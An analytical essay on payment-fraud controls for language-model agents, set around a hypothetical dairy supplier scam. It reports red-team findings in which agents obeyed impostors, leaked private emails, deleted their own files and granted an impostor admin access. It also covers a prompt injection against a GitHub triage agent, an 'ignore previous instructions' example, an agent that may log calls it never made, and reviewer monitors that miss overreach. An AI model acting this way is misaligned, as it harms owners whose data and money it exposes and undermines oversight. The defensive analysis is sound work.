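Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that Meta told Maine's attorney general the breach affected 20,225 people, began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal documents that put the number of affected accounts at about 34,000. Hackers breached about 20,000 of those and changed the user names of more than 3,500. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its figure for that state an upper bound because some account owners may have reset their own passwords.

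An assistant that refused every reset would have kept out the hackers, but also the people it was meant to help. Meta says its automated support increased the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year.

### Agents that obeyed people who didn't own them

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study at several universities, tested more directly how agents decide whom to obey. Its six agents had email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual computers. Each had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

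The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners if the requests didn't look harmful. After a researcher told one agent that time was running out, it gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but when the same person asked for the whole email, the agent provided it with the number and the owner's bank account details still in it.

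The agents were more careful when someone claimed special authority or asked for something plainly improper, but not always.

| What the outsider did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Took the owner's display name in a channel where the agent had already refused them | Noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused |
| Used the owner's display name in a new private channel | Deleted its own memory and settings files and gave the impostor administrator access |
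| Sent fake system commands that claimed to switch off safety rules | Refused |
| Said that a bank account number in a stored email was wrong and asked the agent to change it | Refused to edit the email |

The impersonation worked in the new private channel because the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation there. It relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, as a clerk might with an email that shows only the sender's name. No control compared the sender's user ID with the owner's permanent one, which Shapira and colleagues suggest writing into the agent's instructions. They warn that this is harder when an agent works across many services.

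The refusal to change a bank account number is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would handle supplier payments, because the researcher was asking the agent to bypass its email software and alter the stored file. The thief who wrote to Tarn Valley Dairy asked for a change that the purchasing assistant was supposed to make, through the proper procedure.

Some refusals also rested on poor checks. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. To confirm their decision, they messaged the owner's chat account and were told that the owner still controlled it. They then reassured each other, although both were relying on the same reply. An impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. Inoteq made a similar mistake when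 it emailed a hacked supplier for proof.

Even a permanent user ID identifies an account, not the person using it. *Your email knows where your money is*, by Chadha, describes a simulation by the security company Barracuda in which an attacker had already broken into an employee's mailbox. The attacker used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to help write a convincing phishing email to the chief executive, then took over that mailbox too and used Copilot to find a pending wire transfer of $247,500. The attacker sent the finance team new bank details from the executive's real address, and the team sent the money. Because people redirected the payment, the case is better evidence of how an assistant can speed up an ordinary BEC fraud than of how an agent would handle a payment.

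### Failures without a failure rate

These episodes show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several of the researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. News reports also rarely cover cases where an agent in ordinary use refuses a forged request.

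Companies also choose what to disclose. Meta said in its letter that it disabled the support tool on the day it discovered the attack. Isaac and Tan cite internal documents that record a decision to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and leave all other products on. Both accounts may be true if that experiment was the vulnerable part, but outsiders can't easily tell. Meta also didn't say in the letter how many false requests the tool rejected.

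Staged attacks may be harsher than real ones, because testers can keep trying without fear of arrest, or milder, because a reporter who wants free snacks has less to gain than a thief who wants $48,000. In January 2026, a real attacker targeted an agent that sorted problem reports for Cline, an AI coding tool. Any user of the code-sharing site GitHub could trigger the agent by filing a report. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attack led to unauthorized software with full system access being installed on thousands of computers.

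No one in these episodes asked an agent to change the bank account a company has on file for a supplier. Claudius came closest to a purchasing job, since it had software for tracking suppliers and orders, but at Anthropic a person still had to approve its purchases.

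## Which payment controls carry over to language-model agents?

A payment control carries over well to an agent if it still works after a thief has deceived the agent. Holds, spending caps and limits on who can edit supplier records meet this condition when software enforces them. Callbacks and second approvals meet it only if the company changes how it runs them, because both usually depend partly on the judgment of the person doing the job. No published test seems to have compared these controls on agents that pay suppliers, so these conclusions rest mostly on how the controls work and on evidence from other tasks, such as programming.

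### Two views of what an agent lacks

OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls a human would have in its job. The best argument for this is that companies have never relied on staff to see through every lie. In OpenAI's example, a customer support worker can give refunds and gift cards, and some customers will lie or make threats to get them. The employer expects this, so its software limits how much each customer can receive. The limit holds whether the customer has deceived a person or an agent. OpenAI is less hopeful about filters that try to catch malicious text before an agent reads it, because spotting a well-developed attack is as hard as spotting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it.

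*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, gives reasons to doubt that copying human controls is enough. Its example is a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse because people have instincts about risk, remember who has treated them well or badly, and learn from their employers when to call a manager. They also have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. A language model gets its context as text, and it tends to answer when a worker would check with a boss.

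The strongest version of this argument for payments is that staff fill gaps in the written procedures. A second fraudulent transfer at Medidata failed because a vice president happened to notice an odd reply address. A company that gives an agent only the written rules may lose checks like this one without knowing it had relied on them.

The essay concedes that people can be fooled too. A caller posing as a police officer once persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. The essay's claim that models are "far more gullible than people" rests on anecdotes instead of measurements, and some newer agents resist attacks well. The two positions also overlap, since the essay would have a drive-through agent handle food orders and pass everything else to a manager. They differ mainly over controls that depend on someone noticing an odd request.

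### A callback the agent can't skip

Suppose Tarn Valley Dairy replaces its purchasing assistant with an agent. On March 17 the agent reads the email asking it to move Osgood's payments to a new account. The $48,000 invoice is due about two weeks later.

An agent that can choose whether to phone Osgood probably won't. Agents in the SEA simulation checked only about one claim in seven, although they had instructions to verify suspicious requests. An agent that decides to check may call the number in the email, as Apache's employee called the one on the letterhead. It may also record a call it never made.

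The dairy can take these choices away from the agent:

1. The agent enters the supplier's name and the requested account in a form. It has no permission to edit the supplier record.
2. The accounting software blocks the new account and takes Osgood's phone number from the record, ignoring any number that someone added in the past six months.
3. An employee calls that number through the software and asks which account Osgood wants to use.
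4. The employee types in the digits she hears. The software activates the account only if they match the form and the phone system shows a completed call.

Even if the email fully convinces the agent, it can't redirect the payment, because the real Osgood will give its old account number. This version is probably more reliable than the original procedure, since the human assistant could skip the call or dial the wrong number. It still fails if the thief got his own number into the record seven months ago.

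The dairy could have a second agent make the call, but whoever answers could try to manipulate that agent. A person can easily make the calls instead, since even 200 changes a year would mean fewer than one call per working day.

### A second model as approver

A second approver helps to the extent that the two approvers miss different frauds. The correlation in the earlier formula measures how much their misses overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In another dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

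Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. After adjusting for accuracy and other differences, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A company that buys the two best models may therefore get two approvers that make similar mistakes.

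Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A strong model reviewing a cheaper purchasing agent could likewise approve mistakes that it would have made itself.

Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, which doesn't establish how correlated their errors would be when approving payments. An approver can get a fraudulent payment wrong only by approving it, so the relevant measure is how often both models approve the same fraudulent payment. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Fifteen models deciding by majority vote answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. However, at least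 one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Given the last figure, a company should probably let any model veto a payment instead of counting votes. A fraud would then get through only if every model missed it. Dual authorization already works this way, since either approver can refuse. But vetoes would also block more honest payments. If each of 15 models wrongly blocked 5% of honest payments, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block 54%. Two models would block just under 10%.

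The reviewing model can also work from different information than the agent, whereas Medidata's approvers had all read the same forged email. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a reviewer for Claude Code, a tool in which an agent writes and runs programs. The reviewer receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the documents the agent has read, which may contain a thief's text, and the agent's own explanations, which may be persuasive but wrong.

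At the dairy, such a reviewer would see an instruction to pay Osgood's invoice and an attempt to change Osgood's account. It could block the change because nobody at the dairy had asked for it, but it might allow the change if the agent had standing instructions to keep supplier records up to date. In a test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent.

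Without the documents, the reviewer also can't tell where the agent found an account number. The dairy could make up for this by giving the reviewer information the thief didn't write, such as the phone system's log and the result of the bank's name check.

### People who approve an agent's requests

A person's mistakes should differ from an agent's more than a second agent's would, but only if the person reads what they approve. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it acts, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are safe.

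The same article describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and one permission request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89%. The testers' block rate also fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The published figures are enough to work out how often both failed together.

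| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

The reviewer alone missed 116 dangerous commands. Adding the testers as second approvers would have reduced that only to 110, mainly because the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Correlation between their mistakes and the reviewer's mattered less, since both would still have missed about 100 commands if the mistakes had been independent.

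This experiment probably exaggerates how careless a company controller would be. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, whereas the dairy's controller is approving $48,000 of her employer's money. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making automatic review the default.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval. They may dislike many of the plans, but the figure suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. The dairy could therefore ask its controller to approve only account changes, showing her the old and new account numbers and the record of the call. With 200 changes a year, she would see about four a week.

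### Separate permissions, and how they grow

With software, separated duties become separate permissions. The company can divide them so that the program that reads outside email can't act on it.

| Program | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Suppliers' emails and invoices | Fill in a change request |
| Record software | Change requests and call logs | Update an account after a completed callback |
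| Payment agent | Approved invoices and supplier records | Pay accounts on file, up to a limit |

Even if the mail agent treats everything in the March email as true, it can't change the account. This limit is stronger than a written rule for a clerk, who could ask a colleague to make the change.

However, one agent can still pass a false claim to another. If the mail agent can send the payment agent free text, it may write that Osgood has confirmed the new account, much as Claudius passed the forged board papers to Seymour. A form with fixed fields leaves less room for this. The payment agent should also be unable to pay an account that appears only in a message.

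Permissions tend to grow after a company has divided them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They call it "authority drift" when an agent acts with permissions that are broader or harder to trace than those it was first given. They warn that an agent approved for one harmless task may later gain access to email, files or payments without anyone changing its code.

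At the dairy, this could happen in three steps. The company first lets an agent read invoices and list the ones that are due. An employee then connects the agent to the accounting software to look up order numbers, but uses a login that can also edit records and make payments. Later, the controller tells the agent to "deal with Osgood's invoice", and the agent passes the job and the login to a second agent. The dairy now has an agent that can make payments, although it only approved one that could read invoices. Tymshare's compiler became dangerous in a similar way when the staff gave it a license for an unrelated file.

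Surapani and colleagues recommend that companies reapprove an agent whenever it gets a new tool and give each helper agent less authority than the agent that created it. They also describe an "authorization envelope", an explicit list of the operations, records, recipients and dates a task allows. For example, an agent told to summarize Osgood's invoices would be allowed only to read them, and only until Friday. Separate software treats each attempt to use a tool as a proposal and checks it against the envelope.

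The review makes an argument about design and doesn't measure how much fraud these permissions prevent. It warns that burdensome approval procedures lead employees to set up agents without telling anyone, which would leave the company with permissions it doesn't know about.

### Holds, caps and sender checks

A payment hold needs no judgment from the agent, because software can count the days. It may matter more for agents than for people. The dairy's employees took 16 days to pay after receiving the false email, whereas an agent allowed to pay early could pay within a minute. A hold restores the time in which somebody could discover the fraud, but it only helps if somebody checks.

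A spending cap has to cover total payments as well as single ones. Suppose the agent can pay up to $5,000 without asking anyone. A thief who has redirected Osgood's payments to his own account could collect on ten invoices of $4,800 each. If the dairy also caps total payments to any recently changed account at $5,000 a week, he can collect at most $5,000 that week. The dairy needs an exception for large genuine invoices, which a person should approve.

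A bank's check that the payee's name matches the name on the account carries over if the company's software stops the payment when they don't match. If the agent decides how to handle a mismatch, it may accept the thief's explanation that the account belongs to a parent company.

The same applies to sender authentication. Software can compare the sender's domain with the one on file, but if the agent only reads the result along with the email, the thief can explain a mismatch by writing that Osgood has moved to a new domain. Showing agents where their information came from doesn't reliably help, and in one of Boots's experiments it made violations more common. The dairy's software should therefore reject a change request from an unknown domain before the agent can consider the excuse.

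### Payments that the principal signs in advance

Google's AP2 protocol uses signatures to bind an agent's payment to what its principal approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to do this. If the principal is present, she sees the final purchase and signs it. If she will be away, she signs limits within which the agent can complete a purchase. She signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate, and the other parties check the signatures and limits with ordinary code. This design fits AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, which treats every agent as a potential attacker.

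The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can include a list of allowed payees, a range for each amount and a total budget. If the dairy could pay suppliers this way, its controller might sign a permission to pay Osgood up to $48,000. If a false email then led the agent to attempt a $60,000 payment, or a payment to an unknown company, the check would reject it.

The thief's new account number might still pass. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a payee by an identifier, a name and an optional website, but no bank account. The protocol's first version is for payments such as card purchases, in which the buyer doesn't need the seller's account number, and bank transfers are planned for later. Developers can define new limits, including one that names the account. The controller's signature would then protect the payment if the number on her screen came from a verified record.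 If the thief had already changed that record, she would be authorizing a payment to his account.

*Beyond the Mandate* found no complete public deployment of AP2, so its tests used a system built for the study. Developers can also leave the limits out, as in the sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked. In that sample the customer confirms each purchase, which offers some protection, but a developer who reuses the code for an unsupervised agent would have to add the limits.

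Mastercard's comparable scheme, Verifiable Intent, produces proof of what the principal authorized. According to Louck and colleagues, this proof helps settle disputes but doesn't prevent the payment. A company could use it in a dispute with its bank or insurer over who approved what.

### Where agents are weaker or stronger than clerks

A thief may be able to rehearse an attack on the dairy's agent by renting the model behind it and trying thousands of versions of the email, then sending the dairy only the one that worked. If he practiced on the dairy's human assistant, she might report him.

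Rehearsal is more dangerous when many companies use the same agent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a clerk with an independent 5% chance of acting on a false email. A thief who writes to all of them gets about 50 payments. If all 1,000 instead use the same agent, which acts on 5% of false emails, always the same ones, a randomly chosen email still brings in 50 payments on average. But the thief can expect to find an email that works after about 20 rehearsals, and then all 1,000 companies pay. Real agents vary more than this, because companies give them different instructions and the same model can answer differently each time. Still, an average failure rate will understate the danger if the thief can search for the failures.

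Some attacks work on models other than the one they were designed for. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injections that had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, running each one ten times on newer models. None succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review and 19% without it. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI released a new version of its review software before the results came out. The test also doesn't show how the Claude models would have done against attacks optimized for them.

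An agent faces no punishment, whereas a clerk may lose her job over a false payment, as Pathé's directors did, and may go to prison if she was dishonest. Deterrence matters most against dishonest employees, though, and a confused deputy is honest. Fear can even help the thief, since an employee who is afraid of the chief executive may hesitate to question an order in his name. An agent has no career to protect, but false authority can still deceive it, as it did when the Wall Street Journal's forged board minutes persuaded two agents.

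Agents and other software are better than people at dull work. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as at the beginning, while the testers blocked fewer. A program can compare every invoice with the supplier record at the end of the month, when a clerk might be too busy.

The dairy could also test its agent by sending a copy of it thousands of false requests overnight and counting how many lead to a change of account. It should rerun the test whenever it changes the model or gives the agent a new tool.

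### The controls compared

The last column rates the evidence that each control would work with an agent, which may differ from the evidence that it works with people.

| Control | What it relies on in people | Does that hold for agents? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an odd request | Experience and a willingness to stop | Unreliably, and it varies by model | Moderate: many simulations, few about supplier payments |
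| Callback left to the deputy | Remembering to call and finding a safe number | Poorly | Moderate: simulated personal assistants rarely checked |
| Callback required by software | Reaching the real supplier and recording the answer | Yes, if the agent can't choose the number or write the log | Limited: sound reasoning and human cases, but no direct test |
| Second approval by a model | Different mistakes and different information | Partly, because models share errors | Moderate on shared errors, none on payments |
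| Approval by a person | Attention to each request | Poorly for frequent requests, perhaps better for rare ones | Moderate: one large experiment, on coding |
| Separated duties | The need for an accomplice | Yes, as separate permissions that don't grow | Strong on the mechanism, none on losses prevented |
| Payment hold | Somebody using the time to investigate | Yes, if a person or separate system investigates | Limited: the delay is certain, the discovery isn't |
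| Spending cap | Bank or company software enforcing it | Yes, if it covers total payments | Strong that it limits a loss, weak on how often it would |
| Payee name check | The payer heeding a warning | Yes, if software stops the payment | Limited: no test with agents |
| Sender authentication | The reader noticing the wrong domain | Yes, if software compares the domains | Strong for forged and lookalike domains, but no help with hijacked mailboxes |
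| Signed payment mandate | The principal understanding what she signs | Partly, because false information can come before the signature | Moderate: protocol analysis and tests on sample software |
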